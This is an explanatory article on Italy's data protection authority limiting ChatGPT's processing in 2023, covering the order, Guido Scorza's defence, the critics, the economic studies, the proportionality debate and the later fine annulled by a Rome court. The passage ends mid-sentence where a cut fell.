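# The backlash against Italy's 2023 ChatGPT block and Guido Scorza's replies

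## What did Italy's privacy regulator order in March 2023, and what was Guido Scorza's part?

On Friday 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced an emergency order against OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI switched the service off in Italy the same day and restored it on 28 April, after making the required changes. Deputy prime minister Matteo Salvini, along with academics, lawyers and parts of the press, attacked the order as excessive, legally weak or hostile to innovation. Guido Scorza, one of the authority's four board members, defended it in interviews and newspaper columns.

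### The Garante and its powers

Italy's privacy regulator is the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali ("guarantor for the protection of personal data"), which Italians call Garante Privacy or the Garante. Parliament elects its four board members for a single seven-year term, according to *Il Garante per la privacy*, by the schoolbook publisher Edizioni Atlas. The Garante is one of nine independent authorities that Becchi (2026) examined in *I ritardi nelle nomine alle autorità indipendenti*, along with the competition and stock-market regulators. Because the Garante is independent, ministers may criticise the board's decisions but may not dictate them. The board that dealt with ChatGPT took office in July 2020, more than two years before the government in which Salvini became deputy prime minister.

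The Garante enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that has governed the use of personal data since 2018. Personal data is any information about an identifiable person, and "processing" covers almost anything a company does with it, including collecting it, storing it and training a model on it. Article 58 lets the Garante demand information from a company, order it to comply with the law, and limit or ban its processing, temporarily or permanently. A company that defies such an order can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. In the ChatGPT case, the Garante limited processing in March 2023, ordered specific changes in April, and imposed a fine at the end of 2024.

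### The leak and the March order

On 20 March 2023 ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced this to a bug in an open-source library its servers used to fetch stored user information. A change the company made that day caused a spike in cancelled requests. After a cancelled request, the next user could receive data meant for someone else. The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour window: name, e-mail and postal address, card type, expiry date and the last four digits of the card, but not the full card number. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the bug and apologised. It said it believed that very few people's data had reached a stranger.

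The leak prompted the Garante's inquiry. The authority's final decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante Privacy, 2024), traces the inquiry to press reports of the bug, and the press release of 31 March, reproduced by VareseNews (2023), mentions the leak near the top. The short March order itself, number 112 of 30 March (Garante Privacy, 2023), does not mention the leak. It refers only to "numerous media reports" about ChatGPT and then makes four findings about how the service worked in general.

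The Garante first found that OpenAI gave no notice to the people whose data it used. They included both users and people who had never opened ChatGPT, because OpenAI trained its models partly on text from the public internet, which contains many names and biographies. Second, the Garante found no suitable legal basis for collecting personal data to train the algorithms. The GDPR requires every use of personal data to rest on one of a fixed list of grounds, such as consent, the performance of a contract or the company's legitimate interest. Third, it found that ChatGPT's statements about people did not always match the facts, although the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. Finally, OpenAI's terms reserved the service for people aged 13 and over, but the company did nothing to check users' ages, which in the Garante's view exposed younger children to answers unsuited to their development.

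Based on these findings, the order declares OpenAI in breach of five GDPR articles: 5 (the general principles, including accuracy), 6 (legal basis), 8 (children's consent), 13 (information owed to people) and 25 (data protection by design). It imposes a provisional limitation on processing the personal data of everyone "established" in Italy, effective on receipt. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done and offer any justification, and as a foreign company it had 60 days to appeal to an ordinary court. The 20 days were for the reply and did not delay the limitation, although Meyer (2023), in *Italy bans ChatGPT*, wrote that the company had 20 days to comply.

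Pasquale Stanzione, the Garante's president, issued the order alone. Article 5(8) of the authority's Regulation 1/2000 allows the president to act in the board's place when a matter is too urgent for the board to meet in time. Such an order loses its effect retroactively unless the board ratifies it at its first available meeting, which must be held within 30 days. Stanzione quoted the rule in the March order but did not explain why the other three members could not meet. The board ratified the order on 8 April, nine days after he signed it, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the decision that set the April conditions. That decision does not record who attended the meeting or how they voted.

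### A limit on data and a block on a website

A provisional limitation of processing requires a company to temporarily stop using certain personal data, but the company decides how. When a state blocks a website, by contrast, it usually orders internet providers to refuse connections to the site's address. The site's owner doesn't have to do anything and may not even know. The March order contains no instruction to internet providers and doesn't mention a web address or an app.

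OpenAI responded by blocking access to ChatGPT from Italy. In a letter to users quoted by DT Next, it wrote that it had "disabled ChatGPT for users in Italy at the request of the Italian Garante", and it promised refunds to Italians who had bought a subscription in March. It also maintained that it complied with the GDPR. In theory, a company could obey the order and keep its service open if it handled no personal data of people in Italy, but this is hard for a chatbot that keeps accounts and receives whatever its users type.

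Geoblocking also differed in reach from the order. It stopped OpenAI from gathering new data from users in Italy, but a user in Paris could still ask about Italians whose information was already in the training data. Meyer noted at the time that it was unclear whether the Garante wanted those answers to stop as well. Read literally, an order covering all the personal data of people in Italy would include them.

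From the first day, public language blurred the distinction between the Garante's limit on data processing and OpenAI's block on access, and the Garante contributed to this. An English copy of its press release, *Artificial intelligence*, has the headline "the Guarantor blocks ChatGPT". An interview with Scorza about an earlier order, against the companion chatbot Replika, had carried the headline "Perché abbiamo bloccato Replika" ("Why we blocked Replika"). The jurist Vitalba Azzollini (2023) was more careful in *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale*, and contrasted the order's wording with the "block of the service" that some people were describing. IRIS Merlin, the legal newsletter of the European Audiovisual Observatory, reported that the Garante limited the processing and that OpenAI blocked access as a result.

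### The talks and the April conditions

OpenAI e-mailed the Garante on 3 April to offer a meeting. The next day the Garante sent the company questions about how ChatGPT worked, what it told people about their data, how it kept out children under 13, and what had happened on 20 March. The Garante's board and OpenAI's top managers spoke by video on 5 April. According to DataGuidance (2023), the company promised to be more open about its use of data and to improve its safeguards for children, but maintained that it was complying with the law. In letters of 6 and 7 April it offered to cooperate and asked the Garante to revoke the March order.

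On 11 April the board agreed to suspend the order, but not revoke it, once OpenAI had met seven conditions, all due by 30 April. It also set two more conditions with later deadlines. The table lists all nine, with Garante Privacy's later summary of OpenAI's response to each.

| | What OpenAI had to do | Deadline | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publish a notice telling users and non-users how it uses their data for training, the logic behind it, and their rights | 30 April | A privacy policy and help pages covering training |
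| 2 | Give people, including non-users, a tool to object to the use of data about them that came from third parties | 30 April | An online form for Europeans, plus an e-mail address |
| 3 | Give people a tool to correct false data about them, or to erase the data if correction is technically impossible | 30 April | Research on correction still under way; requests by the same form or by e-mail |
| 4 | Show the notice before sign-up, and to existing users at their first return | 30 April | Links on the home, log-in and registration pages, and a window for returning users |
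| 5 | Stop citing a contract as the legal basis for training on users' data; rely on consent or legitimate interest | 30 April | Legitimate interest |
| 6 | If it chose legitimate interest, give users an easy way to object to training on their data | 30 April | An opt-out form |
| 7 | Add an age gate that shuts out minors on the basis of the age they declare | 30 April | A gate that refuses under-13s and asks those aged 13 to 17 to confirm parental consent |
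| 8 | Submit a plan for real age verification, to start by 30 September | 31 May | A list of options in May; in September, the choice of an outside firm, Yoti |
| 9 | Run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | A newspaper interview with its technology chief, notices in two dailies, a web page and a planned video |

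The nine conditions closely follow the four findings of the March order. Conditions 1 and 4 deal with the missing notice, 5 and 6 with the legal basis, 3 with inaccuracy, and 7 and 8 with children. The Garante ruled out one legal basis and let OpenAI choose between two others. It kept the power to examine that choice afterwards, according to its press release of 12 April, Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023). None of the conditions concerns the security fault behind the leak.

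OpenAI wrote to the Garante on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT reopened in Italy that day, two days before the deadline. Chan (2023) reported the return in *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*, a headline that slightly overstated OpenAI's compliance. OpenAI had not solved the problem of correcting false statements. In its April conditions, the Garante had also asked for an age gate that kept out everyone who declared an age under 18, but OpenAI's gate admitted teenagers who confirmed that a parent had agreed.

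The Garante suspended the limitation but did not cancel its order, although Privacy Laws & Business titled its account *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. The authority kept its investigation open and reserved the right to step in again. When OpenAI presented its information campaign in mid-May, the Garante objected strongly that the company had launched it without agreeing the content first. In June it judged the proposed newspaper and television messages unlikely to reach the intended public.

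### Guido Scorza

Scorza is a lawyer who has spent his career on technology law. He wrote his degree thesis on the legal protection of software, took a doctorate in computer law at Bologna, and co-founded E-Lex, a technology law firm. In October 2016 he joined the Digital Team, a government unit set up to modernise Italy's public services, to handle Italian and EU regulation. In *Guido Scorza*, his profile on the team's website, he recalls choosing law over engineering only at the last minute, and says he had written for years for *La Repubblica*, *Il Fatto Quotidiano* and *L'Espresso*. According to AI Week's conference biography, *Guido Scorza*, he also advised the minister for innovation and sat on a policy subgroup of the Council of Europe's committee on AI regulation.

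Scorza joined the Garante's board in 2020. *Press Review of Sunday, January 18, 2026* (2026) describes him as elected for the Five Star Movement, which by 2023 was in opposition to the government Salvini served in. He kept writing and speaking publicly while in office. The *Videointerviste* section of his website collects podcasts, television appearances and a video series called *Garantismi*, and presents his later book, *Diario di un chatbot sentimentale*, about people's attachment to chatbots.

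Scorza's formal role in the ChatGPT case was smaller than his public one. He defended the March order publicly but did not sign it. The president issued it, and the board confirmed it. The record of the 11 April meeting lists Scorza among the four members who took part in the decision on the April conditions, with Stanzione as rapporteur, the member who presents the case to the others. Scorza was also present when the board adopted the final decision in November 2024, with the vice-president, Ginevra Cerrina Feroni, as rapporteur.

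Scorza resigned in January 2026, and Parliament had still not elected his successor on 2 July 2026, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported in *Privacy*. When he left, all four board members were under criminal investigation in Rome for alleged embezzlement and corruption. The investigation centred on fines for Meta and ITA Airways, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy Guarantor*. Scorza denied any responsibility in his resignation statement, *#cosedaexgarante*.

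## Did the block harm Italian innovation, as Salvini and others said?

Matteo Salvini criticised the March order twice in its first week, with a different complaint each time. On Sunday 2 April 2023 he called it "disproportionate" in an Instagram post, according to iTnews Asia's *Italian minister says country's ban on ChatGPT is excessive*. He argued that there were "dozens" of other services based on artificial intelligence and that singling one out was hypocritical. "We must not be hypocrites: privacy issues affect practically all online services," he wrote, in a message that Wanted in Rome's *Italy bans ChatGPT temporarily over privacy concerns* places on Twitter. He also said that nobody in the birthplace of Galileo, Marconi and Olivetti should have to consider using a VPN to appear to be in another country, "as happens in China and in countries without freedom". Neowin's *Italian deputy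 prime minister calls ChatGPT block excessive* adds that he made an exception for crime and threats to national security.

Two days later, at the Foreign Press Association in Rome, he said ChatGPT was a work tool for young people, companies and start-ups, and that without it Italy would have "a gap compared to all other European countries". He added that if one EU country in 27 had acted, either the other 26 were "distracted, tolerant and uninterested" or there had been "too much zeal". Futurism's *AI Italiano* reports these remarks and notes that other European authorities were already considering action.

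The comparison with China describes Italian users' experience fairly well, since the site refused their connections and they could get around the block with a VPN. But the mechanism was different, because OpenAI itself blocked Italian users, whereas in China the state filters the internet.

### Floridi's objections

Luciano Floridi, an Italian philosopher of technology who then worked at Oxford and Bologna, made a fuller case against the block in a HuffPost interview. The English text appears in BIIA's *Elon Musk's open letter and the Italian ban of ChatGPT*. Floridi called the Garante's move "a draconian reaction which to me seems potentially excessive", but he shared many of the regulator's concerns. He said that ChatGPT had no real age filter, that there was a privacy risk, and that OpenAI's handling of data was "certainly not up to European standards". He wanted stricter registration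 and tighter data rules, and objected to the jump from "free for all" to "blocked".

He expected people to keep using ChatGPT through VPNs, which would divide those who knew how from those who didn't. Schools could no longer legally teach pupils to use the tool well, and researchers and programmers would lose something they used every day. He said Italy was "now out of the development of this technology". To be consistent, the Garante would also have to block similar products from Google, Meta and Microsoft, which had already built such a system into its search engine.

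His objection to the law itself was more conditional. He argued that a language model is a statistical system and will always make mistakes. GPT-4, for example, had recently described Floridi as a Belgian philosopher. If the Garante was demanding permission for every Italian web page used in training, and answers that were always correct, it was "asking for the impossible", and such a law left no option but to ban the tool. He compared this to applying the rules for carriages to cars. It also reminded him of Italy's ban on cultivated meat, which the government, including Salvini, had adopted as a bill a few days earlier. He preferred to regulate what people do with a technology.

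Floridi stressed the "if" and hoped he had misread the order. The April conditions suggest that he largely had, since they required neither permission for every web page nor infallible answers. He was more accurate about the technical difficulty of correcting false statements, which OpenAI had not solved when the service reopened. When he forecast that Italy was out of the technology's development, he did not know that the block would last four weeks.

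*Theorizing the regulation of generative AI*, a later academic paper, makes a similar criticism to Floridi's, calling the ban a "flawed regulatory endeavour" that ignored what is technically distinctive about these models. Others thought the existing law was adequate. Vincenzo Tiani, a privacy specialist quoted in Fontana and Toniolo's *Italy is leading the fight against AI*, attributed most of the criticism to "intellectual laziness". He said the GDPR is "very elastic" because it sets out principles and leaves companies to prove that they have respected them. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who was helping to write the EU's AI Act, also said that national authorities could apply the GDPR effectively to AI. Several Italian researchers and entrepreneurs disagreed and launched a petition for ChatGPT's return and for new rules on AI.

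### Italy as the odd one out

Much of the foreign coverage presented Italy as an exception. iTnews Asia called it "the first Western country to take action against a chatbot powered by artificial intelligence", and Wanted in Rome used nearly the same words. Fontana and Toniolo described Italy as "leading the fight against AI" and reported comparisons with Luddite policies elsewhere. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, a 2023 paper by the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky, treats the order as internet censorship and lists in a footnote China, Russia and North Korea as countries that had banned ChatGPT before Italy.

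Calling Italy the "first Western country" to block ChatGPT was accurate, but it could lead readers to group Italy with countries such as Russia, Iran and North Korea. The lists also mixed different situations, since OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in those three countries. Not every foreign headline made this comparison. Meyer, in Fortune, focused on OpenAI's conduct, telling readers that the ban would last until the company made its product respect Europe's privacy laws.

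Some Italian commentators rejected the picture of a backward country. A writer in the University of Verona's Univrmagazine called Italy's supposed hostility to innovation a cliché and found it more puzzling that other EU countries had not yet followed. A commentary in Bollettino ADAPT (2023) said the reaction had been mostly negative, as if the Garante were obstructing technological progress. The online journal Terzogiornale mocked a "chorus" of libertarians, led by *La Repubblica*, and said Salvini had put the reactionary seal on their protests.

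### The reply that innovation must respect rights

In an interview with Floridi, the interviewer relayed the Garante's answer to the charge that it was hostile to progress. The interviewer told him that the authority had said on HuffPost that it had nothing against progress, but that innovation could not come at the expense of people's rights, and that it had to block ChatGPT because the system had learned from the data of billions of people. The interviewer attributed this to "the Italian Data Protection Authority" and called the speaker "he", without saying whether he was Scorza or another board member.

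This claim is about who should bear the burdens of innovation, and it is consistent with the order having had downsides. Ruben Razzante defended the order on the same ground in *Intelligenza artificiale, dal Garante un altolà opportuno* ("a timely halt from the Garante", 2023), arguing that innovation has to go together with fundamental rights. The argument is sound insofar as a company cannot excuse a breach of data protection law by pointing to the usefulness of its product. But it does not show that stopping the processing at once protected those rights better than a deadline would have, which is the kind of compromise Floridi had asked for.

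The reply, as quoted to Floridi, also doesn't address the charge of hypocrisy, but the Garante's record partly rebuts it. Il Foglio (2023) recalled that the authority had issued a similar order against TikTok in early 2021 and lifted it once the company promised stronger age checks. The Garante had also acted against the chatbot Replika shortly before it turned to ChatGPT. So OpenAI was not the only company treated this way, and at least one earlier order had also ended with commitments from the company. Salvini was still right that many services with privacy problems stayed online, and the March order did not explain why ChatGPT came before the others. That is a fair complaint about the Garante's priorities, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI was complying with the law.

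Il Foglio found a different inconsistency, observing that companies would need artificial intelligence to meet the Garante's demands on users' ages, even though the Garante was restraining that technology. In 2021 the regulator had welcomed TikTok's promise to consider using it to identify children under 13.

### What happened to software developers

Researchers have since tested Salvini's prediction of a gap with the rest of Europe and found some disruption during the block, but little sign that Italy fell behind permanently. The best evidence is about programmers, who adopted ChatGPT early and leave a public, time-stamped record of their work on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code.

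Three studies use that record. Each compares the change in Italy with the change in nearby countries over the same dates, assuming that activity would otherwise have moved in parallel. Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote the first while ChatGPT was still unavailable in Italy. They later wrote a larger analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which they said superseded the first. In *Beyond Code* (2025), Bonabi, Bana and colleagues followed developers for 16 weeks.

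| Study | Developers | Compared with | Dates in 2023 | Overall effect of the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | About 8,200 | Austria, France | 27 March to 11 April | Software releases down by about half for two working days, among developers who listed an employer or other organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second version | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | 27–30 March and 3–6 April | No significant change in output; fewer issues closed |
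| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | France, Portugal | 4 February to 26 May | Coding activity down 6.4% |

The claim that Italian developers' output fell by 50% comes from the paper's first version. "Output" here means a release, a finished version of a program that others can download. On an average day, 2.4% of the developers with an affiliation published one, and the block lowered that chance by 1.2 percentage points on 3 and 4 April. The sample included roughly 960 such developers in Italy, so the 50% drop means that about a dozen fewer people published a release on each of those two days. Broader measures of their activity showed no significant change, and neither did the work of developers without an affiliation. The effect on releases disappeared over the next three working days.

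When the same economists studied more than four times as many developers, they found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. But the daily chance that a developer closed an "issue", an entry that records a bug or request, fell by about a third from 1.4%. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to be active on the first two working days of the block, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that these developers had been losing time on ChatGPT code whose faults they could not easily recognise, though they concede that the chatbot may simply have been a distraction. They still advise governments to weigh the economic cost before banning a digital tool.

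Bonabi and colleagues' findings are less favorable to the Garante. They counted new projects, code changes and proposals to merge changes, and found 6.4% less of this activity in Italy during the block. It returned to its earlier level after 28 April. Over the block's 18 or so working days, the loss amounts to a little more than one day's work per developer. Developers also took up new programming languages 8.4% less often, although the statistical support for that figure is weaker.

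The weekly estimates suggest the 6.4% drop was not steady. Activity was about 8% lower in the first week and 7% lower in the fourth, with no significant fall in between. The fourth week included 25 April, a public holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France. The researchers adjusted for the number of working days, but that does not account for people who also took the Monday off for a long weekend.

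The two teams' findings on beginners conflict. Bonabi and colleagues found that the newest quarter of users did 15.2% less during the block, while more experienced users showed no significant change. They attribute the disagreement to the other study's four-day window, which they consider too short given the pace of software work. That cannot fully explain it, because their own estimates show overall activity falling in the first week, when Kreitmeir and Raschky found no fall. The teams also defined beginners differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky classed anyone who had opened an account since 2017 as less experienced, which was about half their sample. Nobody has yet reconciled the two results, and neither supports a confident claim that the block helped or hurt beginners.

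All three studies cover only public projects, so they miss most of the code that companies write for themselves. They also count people who got around the block as if they had lost access, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

Many Italians at least looked for a way around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that Google searches about VPNs in Italy rose by 52 points on Monday 3 April, the first working day of the block, and averaged 21 points above the expected level that week. These are points on Google's index of relative interest, which runs from zero to a peak of 100, and cannot be converted into numbers of downloads or users. Data on Tor, a free network that hides a user's location, reflect actual use. The number of Italians connecting through Tor "bridges", entry points that are harder for websites to detect, rose by about 9%, while use of ordinary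 Tor connections barely changed.

This partly supports Floridi's prediction of a divide. The tools were easy to find, but many employers forbid VPNs on their networks and devices. A freelance programmer could be back on ChatGPT within an hour, while an employee at a large company might have had to wait for OpenAI and the Garante to reach an agreement.

### Investors and financial analysts

The largest estimate of harm comes from the stock market. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, matched 228 listed Italian companies with 228 similar ones elsewhere in Europe. They then singled out information and professional services as the industries whose tasks ChatGPT could most readily take over or assist. During the block, shares in Italian companies in these industries did about 9% worse than the comparison group would predict. Younger and smaller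 companies also did about 7% worse than older and larger ones. The researchers infer that ChatGPT, as a cheap tool, had been helping newcomers catch up with established rivals, and that the block protected those rivals.

The 9% is a difference between groups of companies. Bertomeu and colleagues found no significant reaction in the Italian market as a whole, either to the block or to ChatGPT's return. Their estimate gives large companies more weight, so bad news at a few of them could explain much of the difference. The exposed shares also failed to recover in the two months after the service came back. The researchers suggest that the episode had shaken investors' confidence in Italian regulation, and they may be right. But if the loss of ChatGPT had caused the fall, its return should have reversed at least part of it, and the lack of a rebound is equally consistent with another cause. To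 rule out general nervousness about Italy, the team checked how the same industries had reacted when Moody's lowered its outlook on Italian government debt in August 2022, and found no similar drop. That makes general nervousness a less likely explanation, but the check doesn't test whether industry news from April 2023 caused the fall.

Jeremy Bertomeu drew a political conclusion from the work, saying in WashU's news article *A cautionary tale* (2023) that "no one asked the Italian regulatory agency to ban ChatGPT." He faulted the Garante for not doing a cost-benefit analysis or consulting affected parties and elected officials. The point about costs is reasonable, but consulting politicians on an individual case would be hard to reconcile with the independence that Italian law gives the authority.

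His team's evidence on financial analysts is more convincing, because it compares analysts who followed the same company at the same time. During the block, analysts based in Italy became 11 percentage points less likely than foreign analysts to issue a forecast in a given month. The peer-reviewed version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), focuses on analysts and how they process information, and its abstract no longer mentions the fall in share prices. It reports that analysts in Italy used less AI-generated text during the block and that forecasts became less accurate. The gap between buying and selling prices for shares also widened, a sign that investors had less information. The decline in forecasts was sharper among analysts with a technical background and those whose earlier reports had looked most like chatbot writing.

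## Was the order lawful and proportionate?

Under Recital 129 of the GDPR, part of the law's explanatory preamble, a regulator's measures should be appropriate, necessary and proportionate. The regulator should also give reasons, and hear those a measure would harm before adopting it. Within weeks, lawyers had criticized the March order on each of these points.

### Urgency and the president's signature

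Carlo Blengino, a lawyer in Turin, objected that Pasquale Stanzione had acted alone on grounds of exceptional urgency without explaining what was urgent. ChatGPT had been available for four months and the leak was ten days old when Stanzione signed the order.

The text of the order supports Blengino. *ChatGPT interdit en Italie* (Wery, 2023) includes a French translation of it, made with ChatGPT's help. The closest Stanzione came to giving a reason was citing the risk to children under 13. That risk is a reason to act soon, but it doesn't explain why the four board members could not hold a meeting. The board held a video call with OpenAI six days later.

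The leak probably doesn't explain the hurry, because OpenAI had already fixed the bug and halting processing could not undo the exposure.

The best reply to Blengino is that the board ratified the order within the time its rules allowed. That shows that the board supported the measure, but not that there had been an emergency. The legal scholars Pollicino and De Gregorio made a more practical criticism in *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT*. They thought that involving the other board members earlier would have helped, and that talking to OpenAI first could have avoided a ban.

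### Could OpenAI obey the order as written?

Blengino also argued that nobody could single out the data of people in Italy. To comply fully, for example, OpenAI would have had to search the American newspaper archives used as training text for everyone who lived in Italy, whatever their nationality, and freeze only those people's data. Stanzione had not indicated which data or which uses he had in mind. Blengino suspected that strict compliance meant shutting down the whole model, and said he would first have advised OpenAI to block access from Italy.

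Azzollini argued that this difficulty counted against OpenAI. The GDPR gives individuals the right to have data about them corrected, erased or frozen. If OpenAI could not isolate the data of people in Italy for the regulator, it presumably could not isolate one person's data on request either, which would itself breach the GDPR.

Her argument shows that technical difficulty doesn't excuse OpenAI. It is weaker as a defense of the order, because Stanzione had warned of criminal as well as administrative penalties for disobedience, and a company facing such penalties needs to know what will satisfy the regulator. In April the Garante settled for its more modest conditions on objection and correction.

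### Thin reasoning

On the day of the announcement, Wery complained that the Garante had "brought out the bazooka". He found the decision poorly reasoned and thought it missed the fundamental questions about how the GDPR applies to AI. The hardest of these is what legal basis a company can have for training a model on other people's data, which Stanzione addressed in a single sentence.

In the Garante's defense, a provisional measure rests on a first look at the facts, and Stanzione expressly left the inquiry open. But in his brief order he somewhat overstated the problem, writing that OpenAI gave users no information. Blengino objected that a privacy notice existed, and Azzollini replied that it lacked essential elements. When the Garante fined OpenAI in 2024, it too objected to shortcomings in the privacy policy, not the lack of one.

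Even sympathetic lawyers disagreed about the legal basis. Azzollini thought OpenAI could not rely on legitimate interest, because ChatGPT's errors harmed the people whose data it used. Six days after her article appeared, the Garante offered OpenAI that option. Her test was stricter than the GDPR's, under which a company can rely on its legitimate interest unless a person's rights outweigh it, even if the two do not coincide.

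### The three steps of proportionality

A measure is suitable if it helps to achieve its aim. The March order meets this test, though it helped some people more than others. Once OpenAI blocked Italian users, it stopped collecting their conversations, and children in Italy could no longer reach the chatbot without a workaround. The block did much less for people whose names were already in the training data. Pollicino and De Gregorio also questioned its effectiveness, citing reports of a 400% surge in VPN downloads. But a measure doesn't have to work perfectly to be suitable, and the order also led OpenAI to begin talks with the regulator within days.

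The second step, necessity, is whether one of the milder measures in Article 58 would have worked as well. A warning was a poor fit because the GDPR reserves warnings for processing that a company is still planning. A reprimand would have put the breaches on record but changed nothing by itself. The serious alternative was an order to comply by a deadline. The Garante used that power in its 11 April decision to impose its nine conditions. It could have sent much the same list on 30 March and kept the limitation in reserve.

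Stanzione wrote that the limitation had to cover everyone in Italy because OpenAI did not check ages. This makes some sense, since a company that cannot tell children from adults cannot stop using only the children's data. But the Garante later accepted, as a first step, a gate that relied on the age users declared, and OpenAI had one ready 17 days after the April decision. The Garante let real age verification wait until the end of September. It is hard to see why the lack of it required an immediate stop in March if the regulator could tolerate it for five more months in April.

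The strongest argument that the order was necessary is that OpenAI might not have responded to a deadline. The company offered to meet the Garante only after the order, and much of its cooperation may have been due to losing the Italian market. Nobody can know whether a deadline would have worked, because the Garante did not ask OpenAI to cooperate before issuing the order.

The last step is to weigh a measure's benefits against its harms. Pollicino and De Gregorio pointed out that the order does not mention users' freedom to access ChatGPT. *ChatGPT, dati e identità personale*, an Italian academic article from October 2023, discusses the balance between data protection, freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. Stanzione, who signed the order, mentioned only data protection. In the order's favor, it was provisional, the block lasted four weeks, and the measured economic damage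 was limited. When he signed it, however, it had no end date, and he could not have known that the talks would go quickly.

On this evidence, the order fails the proportionality test, or at least the Garante never showed that it passed. The Garante had the power to limit processing and plausible grounds for intervening, but it did not explain why giving OpenAI a short deadline to comply would not have been enough.

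### Was the Garante bound to act?

Azzollini put the rule-of-law defense most plainly. She wrote that applying the law "is not an option" for an administrative authority, meaning that it must do so. In her view, the authority must first protect people's rights, and only then can it open the cooperative dialogue that many critics wanted.

She was right that a regulator may not ignore a breach because the law seems outdated or the product is popular. But the regulator does not have to choose the most severe response. In September 2024, in a German case about a savings bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that an authority that finds a breach need not use its corrective powers where that would not be appropriate, necessary or proportionate. The GDPR also does not put intervention before dialogue, since its preamble provides for hearing the company first.

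Scorza described a more cautious sequence in 2025, after the Garante had ordered the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to stop using Italians' data. In Italpress' *DeepSeek, Scorza (Garante Privacy) “Regole valgono per tutti i Paesi”*, he said he hoped the measure would not become "a standard procedure". Before ordering the stop, the Garante had asked the companies behind the service for information and given them 20 days to reply. Two answered that they had no plans to be present in Italy and did not recognize the Garante's jurisdiction. Scorza said this left the authority with no other solution. The headline quotes him as saying that the rules apply to all countries.

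In these remarks, Scorza holds that a company serving people in Italy must follow the rules there wherever it is based, but that a stop order comes after questions have failed. With ChatGPT, the Garante issued the order first and sent its first questions five days later. Scorza was talking about DeepSeek and did not criticize the earlier order. Still, his description of what the Garante did in 2025 is close to what Pollicino and De Gregorio thought it should have done in 2023.

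### Who switched ChatGPT off?

Several defenders of the order attributed the shutdown to OpenAI. A commentary in Social Europe argued that the company had weeks to explain itself but "decided to discontinue its service in Italy". Azzollini also wrote that OpenAI could in theory have kept the service open without the data in question, though she doubted that this was a real choice.

She also read "limitation" rather narrowly, as making selected data inaccessible, and cited recital 67 of the GDPR. That recital concerns an individual's right to have data frozen, which the Italian text also calls *limitazione*. The regulator's power in Article 58 is broader and expressly includes a ban on processing.

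Other readers took the order to mean that the service had to close. Lucio Scudiero wrote in Il Foglio that it effectively required the ChatGPT interface to be inaccessible from Italy. Meyer likewise wrote in Fortune (2023) that the authority wanted OpenAI to stop serving users there.

Scorza appears to have taken the same view. The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023) includes an article from 31 March, written while the chatbot was still working in Italy. It reports that Scorza told Wired Italia that OpenAI had to comply with the authority's request to block access from the country. This is a paraphrase in another language, so Scorza may have spoken of a request to "block access" or of a limit on data that would have this result. Either way, his remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI closed the service on its own initiative.

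The Garante's later language also suggests that the closure followed from its order. In two of the April conditions, the board referred to the "possible reactivation of the service". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, although the Garante is independent of the government.

The most accurate account is in Legge Zero's *Chi può spegnere l'IA?*, which says that the Garante decided on the block and OpenAI carried it out. It also notes that DeepSeek did not comply with the order it received, so a company can refuse, at least for a time. OpenAI chose to obey and decided on the technical means, but the limitation took effect at once, and closing access was the only quick way to comply. The Garante therefore shares responsibility for a result it could easily foresee.

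### The fine and the Rome court

The Garante notified OpenAI of formal charges in January 2024, heard the company in April, and adopted its final decision on 2 November. It announced the decision on 20 December, according to *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025). The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. The breaches, listed in the judgment on OpenAI's appeal (Tribunale di Roma, 2026), overlap only partly with the findings of March 2023.

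| Subject | March order | Decision of November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | None given to users or non-users | Shortcomings in the privacy policy |
| Legal basis | No suitable basis for training | No proof that OpenAI had identified a basis before it began |
| Accuracy | Answers did not always match the facts | Not among the breaches listed |
| Children | No age check | No system for verifying age |
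| Leak of 20 March | Not mentioned | OpenAI did not notify the Garante |
| Information campaign | Not yet ordered | OpenAI did not run the campaign ordered in April 2023 |

After a full inquiry, the Garante maintained three of its four original complaints, two of them in a narrower form. The complaint about legal basis became a finding that OpenAI had failed to show it had done the necessary legal analysis in time.

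OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds, including that the fine was unfair in itself and in its amount. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full sum. On 18 March 2026 Judge Damiana Colla annulled the whole decision on the first ground alone, that the Garante no longer had the authority to make it.

Her reasoning relies on the GDPR's "one-stop shop" rule. Under it, a company whose main or only EU base is in one country deals chiefly with that country's regulator when its data processing affects people in several countries. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the March order, and the Irish regulator formally recognized it as the company's EU base on 15 February 2024. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before that date, and it sent only the continuing matters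 to Ireland.

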